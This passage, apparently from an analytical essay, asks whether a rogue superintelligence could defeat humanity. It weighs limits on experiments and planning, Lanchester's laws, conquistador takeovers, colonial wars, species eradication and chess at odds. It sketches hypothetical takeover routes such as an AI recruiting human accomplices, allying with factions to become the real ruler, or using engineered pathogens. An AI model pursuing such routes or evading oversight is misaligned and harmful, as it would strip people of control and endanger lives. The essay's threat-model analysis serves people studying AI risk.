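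He does not claim that it would know the theory was true, and webcam footage would not be enough to establish that. For an apple near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are around one part in a billion. Over a one-meter fall, that is roughly a nanometer, hundreds of thousands of times smaller than anything an ordinary webcam would show. A great mind might think of both theories, along with many wrong ones that fit the same three frames, but it would need better measurements to choose between them.

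A commenter on Heninger's pinball essay makes the same point with invented numbers. Suppose the published evidence puts the chance that a food causes some illness between 30% and 70%. A superintelligence that reads every study and matches shopping receipts with medical records might narrow this to between 56% and 68%, but narrowing it further would require an experiment.

An AI could read the results of centuries of experiments, so it would start with much more than three frames, and the dispute about the apple is a little beside the point. Nobody knows how many more experiments it would need to make something decisive in a conflict, such as a weapon or a workforce of robots that could replace people. The number probably differs greatly between technologies.

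Experiments also take time that faster thinking can't remove. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes s times faster, the project takes

1 − f + f/s

of its original time, which can never be less than 1 − f. Another commenter says that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would reduce 367 days to 365. Grace describes a future in which science becomes extremely fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she gives medicine as an example of a field where it was not.

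The commenter who mentions the vaccine draws the opposite lesson. If ordinary humans can get so far by thought alone, they would not risk the planet on the assumption that a superintelligence couldn't go from there to a deadly virus. Much of the year spent developing a vaccine goes to making sure it is safe, and an attacker doesn't need approval. A better scientist also wastes fewer experiments. The person they are arguing with replies that computation would still not be enough without a lot of laboratory work. That seems right for anything new, and the work would need equipment, materials and somebody to handle them. An AI could save time by running many experiments at once, but it would then need more laboratories and be easier to notice.

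I think the bottleneck is therefore better evidence against a sudden victory than against an eventual one.

An AI willing to wait could do much of its research while still cooperating with humans, who might pay for the laboratories.

### Headroom

Grace uses *headroom* for the room for improvement above human performance. Some tasks have little because people already do them almost perfectly. For example, no machine can solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than the best people do. In other tasks, people already get most of the possible value. If today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, even a genius couldn't make one twice as good. A task can also lack headroom because it is too hard for anybody, like predicting the weather far in advance.

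Grace guesses that there is a lot of room overall to outperform humans, and she lists tasks where this seems likely. Some depend mainly on the speed of thought. In others, humans use clumsy methods. For example, she notices that she uses her intuitions about water to reason about macroeconomics. She also includes competitive tasks, because there is always more to gain from beating an opponent who keeps fighting back.

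A limit on some tasks is also weak evidence of a limit on overall capability. A reader of Heninger and Johnson imagines an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies around the world. This AI could not forecast the weather a year ahead, but it would be far more capable than humanity.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see less room for AI to outperform people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that chess is a misleading guide because few real tasks expose human limitations so badly. In many other tasks, they think, people are already close to the best possible performance, and the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting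 events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems do at these tasks.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, an AI might not need to be better at persuading a typical person. It could contact many people and look for the few who would help. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. A limit on average persuasiveness would make it hard to win over a particular general or a whole electorate, but would not stop an AI from finding some accomplices.

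Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Grace, they trace the power of modern humans to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than better brains, and they think AI could add to that power in the same way. They therefore want to limit what AI systems can access and monitor what they do, so that the systems don't acquire power even as their capabilities grow.

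This distinction explains why a brilliant system with no access to anything might achieve little at first, but it doesn't settle who would win. People who expect humans to lose accept that such a system might start out weak, but they dispute that humans could stop it from turning its intelligence into power.

### Long plans and human tools

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue that AI will surpass people at many technical jobs but gain little advantage in long-term strategy, because extra intelligence helps less the further ahead you plan. A sophisticated forecast beats a simple one over days or weeks. Over longer periods, events become so uncertain that both do about as well as a rule of thumb. An AI engineer would therefore be much better than a human engineer, but an AI chief executive might be hardly better than a human one.

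Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the cognitive test scores of Swedish men, taken from army entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. Grace similarly notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of world domination.

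These figures show that small differences in intelligence among people don't determine who leads, but they are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. AI Impacts also suggests that companies may choose leaders partly for charisma and accept lower test scores to get it. That could explain the Swedish scores even if intelligence helps every leader.

Barak and Edelman give another reason to doubt that AI will become good at long plans, which is that such plans are hard to learn through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a system tries out actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. If the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a chance d of leading to a dead end, the system's chance of reaching the reward is (1 − d)^H. With d = 1% and H = 1,000, that is about 1 in 23,000, so the system rarely learns anything. This is a real difficulty for systems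 that have to learn a long plan from its final result, but a system could also learn from success at shorter tasks and combine what it has learned. When Barak and Edelman were writing, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games, but that has since changed. The difficulty also affects whether anyone can build a superintelligence, while the odds of surviving a conflict with one already assume that somebody has.

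Barak and Edelman's other main point is that an AI would face humans with AI tools of their own, built for short tasks such as writing secure software or checking a plan. They think that humans with these tools could compete with an AI that has long-term goals. They add that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people could use work that they could not have done themselves. Grace similarly says that an AI artist would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use AI art systems.

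Tools narrow the gap, but they may not close it. AI Impacts doubts that humans with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Barak and Edelman themselves mention that teams of a human and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone, but that the human is probably now superfluous. They would answer that chess is not like running a country. Grace expects an AI that acts for itself to keep an advantage where speed matters, such as in fast-changing strategic situations, because people need time to consult their tools. A war would include many such situations.

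A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs only one long plan that works, so they would have to show that every long plan fails. That standard is too strict if the question is about odds. If most long plans fail and a failed attempt alerts humanity, the existence of one good plan does not make an AI likely to win, because the AI must also distinguish that plan from the ones that only look good.

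### Positions that nobody could win

The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks a lone superintelligence would be in a losing position. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, takes its central idea from the *Kobayashi Maru*, a *Star Trek* training exercise that no cadet can win. Hoel, who says he is not a practiced chess player, thinks he could easily beat a mind 100 times smarter than any human by trading pieces if it had only its king and pawns. In the computer game *StarCraft*, where players gather resources and build armies, he expects that a 30-second head start would probably let great human players beat a superintelligence consistently, because its factories would not build any faster even if it thought 100 times faster than they did.

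Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World. You start as one agent with whatever resources you have and must defeat every nation without dying. He compares this to a game of *StarCraft* in which the AI has a single worker and human bases cover the whole map. He believes no strategy could win it consistently, and that an intelligent machine would know this.

Hoel is clearly right that some positions are unwinnable, but it is hard to know whether an AI would be in one. His *StarCraft* figure is a guess, and a real AI might have allies, copies and access to important systems. He also asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. Forecasts for next week are fairly good, but one of his readers gives a better answer, which is that you don't need to predict the weather if your plan works in any weather.

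Even a proof that Conquer the World is unwinnable would not guarantee human survival, since wrecking the world may be easier than ruling it.

### Is it enough to be better than humans?

A common reply to all these limits is that an AI does not have to be omniscient. As one commenter on the pinball essay puts it, the AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans." This reply works when the result depends on which side does better, but not when an attacker has to meet a standard fixed by nature, however badly its opponents are doing.

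Chaos is less of an obstacle when an AI only has to predict better than its opponents than when its plan depends on an accurate forecast. A trader who sees slightly further ahead in a chaotic market can make money from one who does not. But if a plan needs a particular person to make a particular choice next year, that choice is no easier to foresee just because humans cannot foresee it either. Humans can also use unpredictability as a defense. If they choose by lottery which data centers to inspect each day, an AI that cannot tamper with the lottery cannot know where the inspectors will go and would have to be ready for them at every data center.

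The reply that humans understand even less than the AI is weaker against the need for experiments, because human ignorance does not make a new weapon work. Still, the delay affects both sides. If an AI finished its experiments before the conflict began, only the defenders would have to wait, for example for a vaccine, and the delay would favor the AI.

Grace's own list supports the reply about headroom. War is competitive, so an AI could benefit from being better than humans even if neither side came close to perfection. As in the gambling model, the benefit would depend on the size of the AI's lead and how many chances it had to use it.

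The reply does not answer Barak and Edelman, because they already compare the two sides and claim that humans with good tools would not be far behind. Answering them requires showing that the gap would stay large, or that the tools would fail or work against humans.

Hoel also compares the two sides, and claims that humanity's position is too strong. Two commenters on the pinball essay debate the same question using Go, a board game in which a weaker player can receive extra stones at the start. One says that even an infinitely intelligent player, limited to legal moves, would lose to an average human with enough extra stones. The other accepts that this may be true, but replies that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can.

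## Armies from different centuries, small conquering forces and other species

Writers who expect humanity to lose often compare an AI's victory to a real conflict between very unequal sides. In the TIME article that set the 11th century against the 21st, Yudkowsky also imagined *Australopithecus*, a small-brained forerunner of humans, trying to fight *Homo sapiens*. His book with Soares describes a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. According to *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it also describes an Aztec warrior who sees a Spanish gun and cannot know that the stick pointing at him is about to kill him.

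### What a modern army brings with it

Battles between armies with very different weapons can be as one-sided as Yudkowsky suggests. At Omdurman, in Sudan, in 1898, about 25,000 British and Egyptian troops under Herbert Kitchener faced about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, who attacked bravely across open ground. More than 10,000 Mahdists and fewer than 50 of Kitchener's men died.

But Kitchener's soldiers were no more intelligent than the men they killed. They had machine guns, artillery and gunboats, and Kitchener had spent more than two years advancing up the Nile and building a railway across the desert to supply them. People in the 11th and 21st centuries also had the same kind of brain, so a war between them would test their knowledge and equipment rather than their intelligence. A modern brigade in the year 1050 would have no supply lines, so its tanks would stop after a few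 hundred kilometers and its rifles would be useless once the ammunition ran out.

An AI that starts with knowledge and little else is more like an engineer who arrives in 1050 empty-handed. She knows how to make gunpowder and penicillin, but she needs materials, workshops, laborers and a king willing to pay for them. The AI would have one advantage over her, because our world already has factories and laboratories that it could hire or take over. But its enemies would have aircraft and nuclear weapons instead of spears, so it would have to capture modern weapons or make something better.

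Yudkowsky asks readers to picture an alien civilization that thinks at millions of times human speed and is "initially confined to computers". It could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then use the proteins to build artificial life or molecular factories. At a million times human speed, a thousand years of thinking would take about nine hours, but faster thinking would shorten building and testing much less. The comparison with armies from different centuries therefore applies only if the AI can also finish this slower work before humans stop it.

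Choosing armies a thousand years apart also decides the result in advance. The army of 2020 would beat the army of 1020, but it might lose to the army of 2010 because of bad weather. The comparison shows how large a gap Yudkowsky has in mind, but it isn't evidence that an AI would be that far ahead.

### How much quality makes up for numbers

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how far better fighters can make up for smaller numbers. Suppose A fighters face B enemies, and everyone can fire at anyone on the other side. Each of the A fighters disables enemies at a rate a, and each of the B fighters does so at a rate b. Then

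dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes their right-hand sides equal, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The first side wins if aA² is greater than bB² at the start. This is Lanchester's square law:

strength = quality × number².

A force facing ten times its own number therefore needs fighters who are a hundred times as effective. Numbers matter so much because the larger side fires more shots and has more people to share the enemy's fire. In hand-to-hand fighting, where each person can fight only one enemy at a time, the extra fighters have to wait. Strength is then quality × number (the linear law), and being ten times as effective is enough.

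Real battles fit neither law closely, because morale, terrain and supplies also matter. But the laws show how hard it is for a small force to fight everybody at once. Under the square law, a force about 32 times larger can match one whose fighters are each a thousand times as effective. An AI with no soldiers or robots has zero fighters, so its strength under either law is zero, however intelligent it is.

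The small force does much better if it can fight its enemies separately. If 1,000 fighters face 10,000 enemies together, they must be 100 times as effective to break even. If the enemies come in ten groups of 1,000, one after another, their combined strength is 10 × 1,000² instead of 10,000², and the fighters need to be only ten times as effective. Against a hundred separate groups of 100, the fighters would break even if they were only as effective as their enemies.

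### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Impacts, 2020) studied three Europeans of the early 16th century who conquered a great deal with very few men. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but a revolt later drove him out. He returned with a much larger army and captured the city in 1521.

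Francisco Pizarro reached the large Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He seized its emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting, then ruled through him and later through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had taken ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes take over a large region even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place and is also fighting people from its own side. Cortés's expedition, for example, was illegal, and halfway through he had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo is arguing against the belief that an AI could win only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would require something like godlike technology.

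By the final battle for Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Kokotajlo reports that the city had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two armies were of roughly similar size. If Cortés had fought with only his original 500 men, they would have been outnumbered by 160 to 600 to one. By Lanchester's square law, each Spaniard would then have had to be between 25,600 and 360,000 times as effective as an Aztec, an advantage that horses and steel swords could not provide.

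In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later in 2020, Kokotajlo describes conquest as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory wins the conqueror allies for the next battle, and some rivals join without a fight. He imagines a similar AI takeover, in which a human faction with AI advisers defeats its rivals and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

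The alliances are the most worrying part of the story, because humanity is no more united than Mexico was. The people of Tlaxcala, who became Cortés's main allies, had their own reasons for wanting to defeat Tenochtitlan, and a modern government might likewise accept an AI's help against a rival. But a modern government can read that the Spanish, once they had won, broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

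Kokotajlo attributes the conquests partly to technology and partly to skill in diplomacy and strategy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, although they would have known the country much better. He thinks the Spaniards' advantage was experience. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before invading Peru, while the Incas had heard nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

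Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience. None of his cases can test this, because the conquerors were not more intelligent than their opponents.

Kokotajlo calls the Spanish technological lead modest, but one reader of the study quotes a military historian who puts American armies "thousands of years behind" those of the Old World. The historian says a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. If the historian is right, the fall of Mexico shows what an enormous lead in weapons can do and is not evidence that a small lead would be enough. Kokotajlo answers a similar point about armor by noting that many of Cortés's men gave up their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Cortés's force also came close to being wiped out several times.

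The siege of Tenochtitlan, a city on an island in a lake, shows how an army can turn knowledge into equipment. One of Cortés's men was a shipbuilder, who designed a small fleet and organized its construction, but he relied on thousands of Tlaxcalans to carry the timber to the lake. After reading a long history of the conquest, Kokotajlo thought these boats might have been necessary for victory.

### Did disease decide the outcome?

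In the comments on the study, Matthew Barnett argued that disease was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. He cited estimates that Old World diseases eventually killed 90–95% of the native population. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war. Barnett added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African societies had technology no better than the Incas'. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas. He concluded that the main lesson for AI is the danger of engineered pandemics.

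Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that even if disease had cut the American empires' strength by 90%, they would still have been far stronger than the invaders. The invaders would then have beaten a region 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett answered that a civilization that loses 90% of its people does not keep 10% of its power, because its chain of command collapses. Lanchester's square law supports Barnett for a different reason, since under it an army that loses 90% of its fighters keeps only 1% of its strength.

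But smallpox also killed Cortés's allies. If both native armies lose the same share of their warriors, the ratio between them stays the same, but the Spaniards make up more of their own army. If 1,000 Spaniards have 100,000 allies and nine in ten of the allies die, the Spaniards go from 1% of the army to 9%. Disease may therefore have affected who ruled Mexico afterwards more than who won the siege.

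Before reading more about the conquests, Kokotajlo wrote down some predictions, which he later scored in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. He was 80% confident that he would end up giving Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. After his reading, he put the chance definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%, because Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. The revolt against Cortés started after his men massacred some nobles at a festival, and a more careful commander might have avoided it. Kokotajlo had also written in the study that his conclusions might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this caveat after reading three history books.

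Writing the predictions down first was a good precaution, but Kokotajlo also judged the results himself, and the book was a 19th-century history. A commenter objected that modern historians have many more documents and are more careful about whose version of events they accept. The commenter also said that Cortés and Pizarro destroyed two fairly new and very unpopular empires, while the Spanish were much less successful against the Maya, who were already more divided. Division had helped Cortés find allies in Mexico, but among the Maya it meant that there was no single ruler to kidnap.

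Critics could also say that Kokotajlo chose only successful conquerors. He replies that it can't be a coincidence that three men from the same small part of Europe conquered so much within a few decades, and that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. But he found Afonso by guessing that there would be a third example and searching for one, and a search for successful conquerors will not turn up the failures. Asked about failures after his talk, he said that probably half a dozen to a dozen expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513.

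The three conquerors also used similar weapons, and Pizarro copied Cortés's strategy, so they are not three independent cases. The study is good evidence that a small force can bring down an empire, but it doesn't establish how often one would.

### When the better-armed side loses

The side with better weapons does not always win. In January 1879 about 20,000 Zulus, most carrying spears, attacked a British camp at Isandlwana in southern Africa. The camp's 1,800 or so defenders had modern rifles and two field guns, and more than 1,300 of them died. By the square law, the defenders would have needed to be over 120 times as effective as the Zulus to win. But Britain sent more troops, who broke the Zulu army that July, and the Zulu kingdom soon lost its independence.

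Ethiopia had more lasting success. At Adwa in 1896, an Ethiopian army of about 100,000 defeated some 17,000 troops under Italian command, and Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery, some of them from Italy, so the gap in weapons was much smaller than at Isandlwana.

Humans might not be able to catch up with an AI in this way. Menelik's soldiers could learn to use an Italian rifle because they were as intelligent as the Italians. If a superintelligence built weapons on principles that no human understood, capturing one might not help much.

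For his article *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft compiled data on wars since 1800 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other. He measured strength by combining population and the size of the armed forces. The stronger side won about 71% of these wars, but the weaker side's share of victories rose from about 12% in the first half of the 19th century to more than half after 1950.

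Arreguín-Toft attributes the results to strategy. The weaker side won about 24% of the time when both sides fought in the same way, whether directly or indirectly, and about 63% of the time when their approaches differed, as when guerrillas avoided battle with a conventional army.

His figures could encourage either side in a conflict with an AI. The AI might begin as the weaker side, with far fewer people and weapons, and weaker sides have often won. If the AI later became the stronger side, humans might hope to hold out as guerrillas. But the weaker side often won because the stronger side went home. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 and Afghanistan in 2021 because it no longer thought the wars were worth fighting, and it was safe after it left. An AI fighting for its existence could not withdraw to safety in this way, and neither could humans if they were the stronger side.

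The win rates also depend on which conflicts turned into wars. A weak country that expects to lose often gives in without fighting, and a strong one that expects to fail may not attack. The data therefore mostly cover wars that both sides saw some reason to fight, so we can't use 29% as the chance that a much weaker party would win if a conflict were forced on it. The measure of strength also leaves out intelligence and the quality of weapons, the advantages an AI would rely on.

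### What losing meant

Most of the peoples who lost these wars survived. More than a million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, and millions in the Andes speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca empire. But both peoples lost control of their future, so their defeats were mostly cases of disempowerment with survivors.

The losers' fates varied widely. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay whose author claims no expertise in history, compares the Mexica (as the Aztecs called themselves) with the Tlaxcalans, the Māori of New Zealand and the Aboriginal peoples of Australia. After the conquest, the Tlaxcalans received exemptions from tribute and could keep their names and carry arms. The Māori lost most of their land, but they had a treaty with the British Crown and kept some legal recognition. The British treated Australia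 as land that belonged to nobody, and Aboriginal peoples had even fewer rights.

The essay suggests several reasons why the Māori did better. They had quickly adopted firearms, built strong fortifications and had leaders the British could negotiate with. Fighting them was visibly expensive, and trading with them was useful. The British also arrived in New Zealand about 50 years later than in Australia, when opposition in Britain to the mistreatment of colonized peoples had grown. The Māori could at least partly influence all of these factors except the timing, which was luck.

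According to the essay, it is hard to say even with hindsight what the Mexica should have done. If they had killed Cortés, Spain might have sent a larger army, or a less ruthless one. If they had allied with him, they might have saved lives but given up their independence sooner.

When they lost is also debatable. Some historians emphasize that Spanish control spread slowly, and one of Kokotajlo's commenters says that the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933. Kokotajlo thinks the important date is when the losers no longer had a realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences came a century later. This seems the right test for disempowerment by an AI too, because people might notice little change in their daily lives until long after they had lost the ability to take back control.

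Conquerors usually had reasons to keep people alive. Spain wanted miners, farmers and taxpayers, and the British wanted to trade with the Māori. The outcome was often worse where settlers wanted only the land, as in much of Australia. An AI might need human labor at first, but it would lose this reason to spare people if it stopped needing them. The survival of conquered peoples is therefore weak evidence that humans would survive defeat by an AI. The historical record is also biased toward survivors, because peoples who died out left no descendants and often no written history.

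### Humans as the more intelligent species

None of these wars involved a large gap in intelligence, so people also compare humans with other animals. There are more than eight billion humans and well under a million chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans combined. All these apes are stronger than we are for their size, but they now survive only where people leave them enough forest. Humans never fought a war against them, but cut down their forests and hunted them for meat, and the apes could do little to stop it.

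Many large animals did worse. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and the giant marsupials of Australia all disappeared after humans spread around the world. Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to hunting and how much to changes in climate. Hunters could have wiped out the large animals without killing many each year, because such animals breed slowly. If a population can multiply by g in a year when nobody hunts it, hunters shrink it by killing more than

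1 − 1/g

of it each year. An elephant population can grow by about 7% a year at best, so killing 7% is enough to make it shrink. If a rat population can grow tenfold in a year, people have to kill more than 90% of it every year.

By this measure humans are much more like elephants than rats. Human populations rarely grow by more than 4% a year, so an attacker could shrink ours by killing about 4% of us each year. At today's population, however, that would mean more than 300 million deaths in the first year. The Second World War killed perhaps 80 million people in six years. Humans can also respond to an attack in ways that mammoths could not, such as hiding, storing food or striking back.

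Neanderthals are a closer match because they were also human and had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Nobody knows whether they were less intelligent. They lived in small, scattered groups. They also interbred with modern humans, and most people of non-African descent today have some Neanderthal DNA. Their extinction suggests that a species can disappear without being far less intelligent than its rival, but it is weak evidence about how much intelligence contributes to the outcome.

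Grace thinks human dominance over other animals also comes more from accumulated knowledge than from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly the intelligence of other people.

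She is right about the speed of our rise. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so for most of our history our large brains gave us little control over the world. Some extinctions of large animals complicate this, because they happened tens of thousands of years before farming. But the people who hunted those animals had weapons, language and skills taught by earlier generations, as well as large brains.

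However, an AI would not have to build its own culture from scratch. Chimpanzees can't use a human library, but AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so an AI could start with much of the knowledge that took us thousands of years to accumulate. Many copies could also share whatever they discovered. An AI still wouldn't have Bob's shops, ships and factories unless it took them over or persuaded people to work with it. Grace's argument is a good reason to reject the claim that the smarter species automatically wins, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can read and cooperate.

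### Rats, mosquitoes and deliberate eradication

Rats and mosquitoes are the usual examples of weaker species that humans can't get rid of. People have poisoned rats for centuries, and cities are still full of them. In 1955 the World Health Organization launched a campaign to eradicate malaria, largely by spraying insecticide against the mosquitoes that spread it. The organization gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. A few campaigns have succeeded, at least for a time.

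| Target | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Vaccination around each outbreak | No natural cases since 1977 |
| Rinderpest, a disease of cattle | Vaccination of herds | Official eradication in 2011 |
| Rats on the island of South Georgia | Poisoned bait from helicopters | No rats left by 2018 |
| *Anopheles gambiae*, an African malaria mosquito, in Brazil | Treatment of breeding sites and spraying | Gone by the early 1940s, but still common in Africa |
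| *Aedes aegypti*, the yellow fever mosquito, in the Americas | Removal of breeding sites and spraying | Gone from 18 countries by the early 1960s, but later returned |
| Screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh, in North and Central America | Release of sterile males | Pushed back as far as Panama by 2006, but in Mexico again by 2024 |

The two worldwide successes were against viruses, and both depended on vaccines. Smallpox infects only humans, so the virus had no other host once it could no longer spread between people. Local efforts against animals succeeded where people could reach the whole population and keep new animals from arriving. The species often came back where people stopped too soon or left a population nearby.

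Humans would be a hard target in some of the same ways, because the last few might be on remote islands or in submarines. Unlike rats, humans would also understand what was happening. But they are large, slow to breed and much easier to detect than mosquitoes.

The rats also have a protection that humans might lack. People could kill far more rats in London if they were willing to poison everything else in the city, including themselves, but pest control has to be cheap and must not do too much damage to people, farm animals and the environment. An AI that did not need the living world could use methods that we would never consider.

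The choice of rats and mosquitoes also makes survival look easier than it is. People call an animal a pest partly because it keeps thriving among them despite their efforts to remove it, so choosing pests as examples selects for species that survived. Humans wiped out many other animals without trying to eradicate them. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early 19th century. Hunters killed them for food and sport while settlers cleared their forests, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

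## Chess and Go with a handicap: how much advantage offsets skill

Chess players can repeat a contest and change only what each side starts with, whereas nobody can rerun the siege of Tenochtitlan with fewer allies on the Spanish side to see when Cortés starts to lose. A strong player sometimes gives a weak one *odds* by starting without a knight, a rook or a queen. The results show how much extra material it takes to make up for a given disadvantage in skill.

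### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. If a player's rating is d points below the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players expect ½ each. A player who is 200 points weaker expects about 0.24 per game, and one who is 400 points weaker expects about 0.09.

In 2023 a blogger with a rating of about 1100 tried to find out how much help he needed against Stockfish 14, which had an estimated rating of 3549. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, starts with the odds in a normal game. The difference is 2,449 points, so his expected score is

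1 / (1 + 10^(2449/400)) ≈ 1 / 1,300,000.

Nobody could play enough games to check this estimate, and the formula is unreliable for such large differences in skill. titotal thinks his real chance of winning is even lower, about the same as his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. Anyone can predict that he would lose, even without being able to predict any of the moves.

### An amateur with an extra queen

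Then titotal took pieces away from Stockfish.

| Stockfish starts without | Games, roughly | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 10 | 90% |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% |
| A rook | 50 | 2% |
| A knight | A few | 0% |

By the Elo formula, scoring 90% against Stockfish takes a rating of about 3,900, so the queen was worth about 2,800 points to the player and the rook about 1,800. The samples are tiny, and nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate from 55% to nearly 100%, but luck can't explain a jump in his chance of winning from one in a million to nine in ten.

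He tried to avoid big mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), he began with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. After both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, or 50% more. If each side loses x points, the ratio is (39 − x)/(30 − x), which grows with x. Every even exchange therefore helps the side with more material, and it also leaves the stronger player fewer pieces for setting traps.

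A rook is supposed to be worth almost as much as two bishops, but it helped him far less. It starts in the corner and usually joins the game late, so for the first part of each game he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time he could use the rook, he had lost most of his lead. Some of humanity's advantages at the start of a conflict could also be hard to use in time. An army, for example, would be little help if the fight ended before anyone knew where to send it.

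Players also need skill to use a material advantage. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even with an extra queen.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance in resources too great for any intelligence to overcome. He adds that a less intelligent AI under human control, with more resources, might therefore defeat a more intelligent rogue one. But he admits that the experiment tells us very little about what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict. He thinks that having 30% more people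 would not be nearly enough. One of his readers points out that many strategy video games give the computer extra resources at the hardest levels, and people still beat it.

### Engines that play for human mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice for this experiment. It picks the move that does best against the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses to the best reply, so it does little to favor moves that a human would find hard to answer. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish with a rook missing, by steering toward positions that titotal found difficult.

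*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between playing safely and exploiting an opponent's weakness. If you choose each option a third of the time, nobody can exploit you, but you will only break even against everyone. Suppose your opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. If you always play paper, you win half the games and lose only a quarter, but your opponent may notice and switch to scissors. To exploit a weakness, you have to play in a way that a better opponent could punish.

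Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. Its developers first adapted its play to the opponent's strength with a setting called *contempt*. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes how it works. The user enters the rating difference between the players, and the program adjusts its estimates of the chances of a win, draw or loss to match. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares this to asking Leela for ideas that give the best winning chances against somebody rated 400 points lower.

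In early 2024, Leela's developers put versions of it on Lichess that start without various pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that the version without a queen played at about 1800 on the site's scale for games of roughly ten minutes. On that scale, titotal was rated 1600, so the rating formula gives him an expected score of 24% against that version, compared with the 90% he scored against Stockfish.

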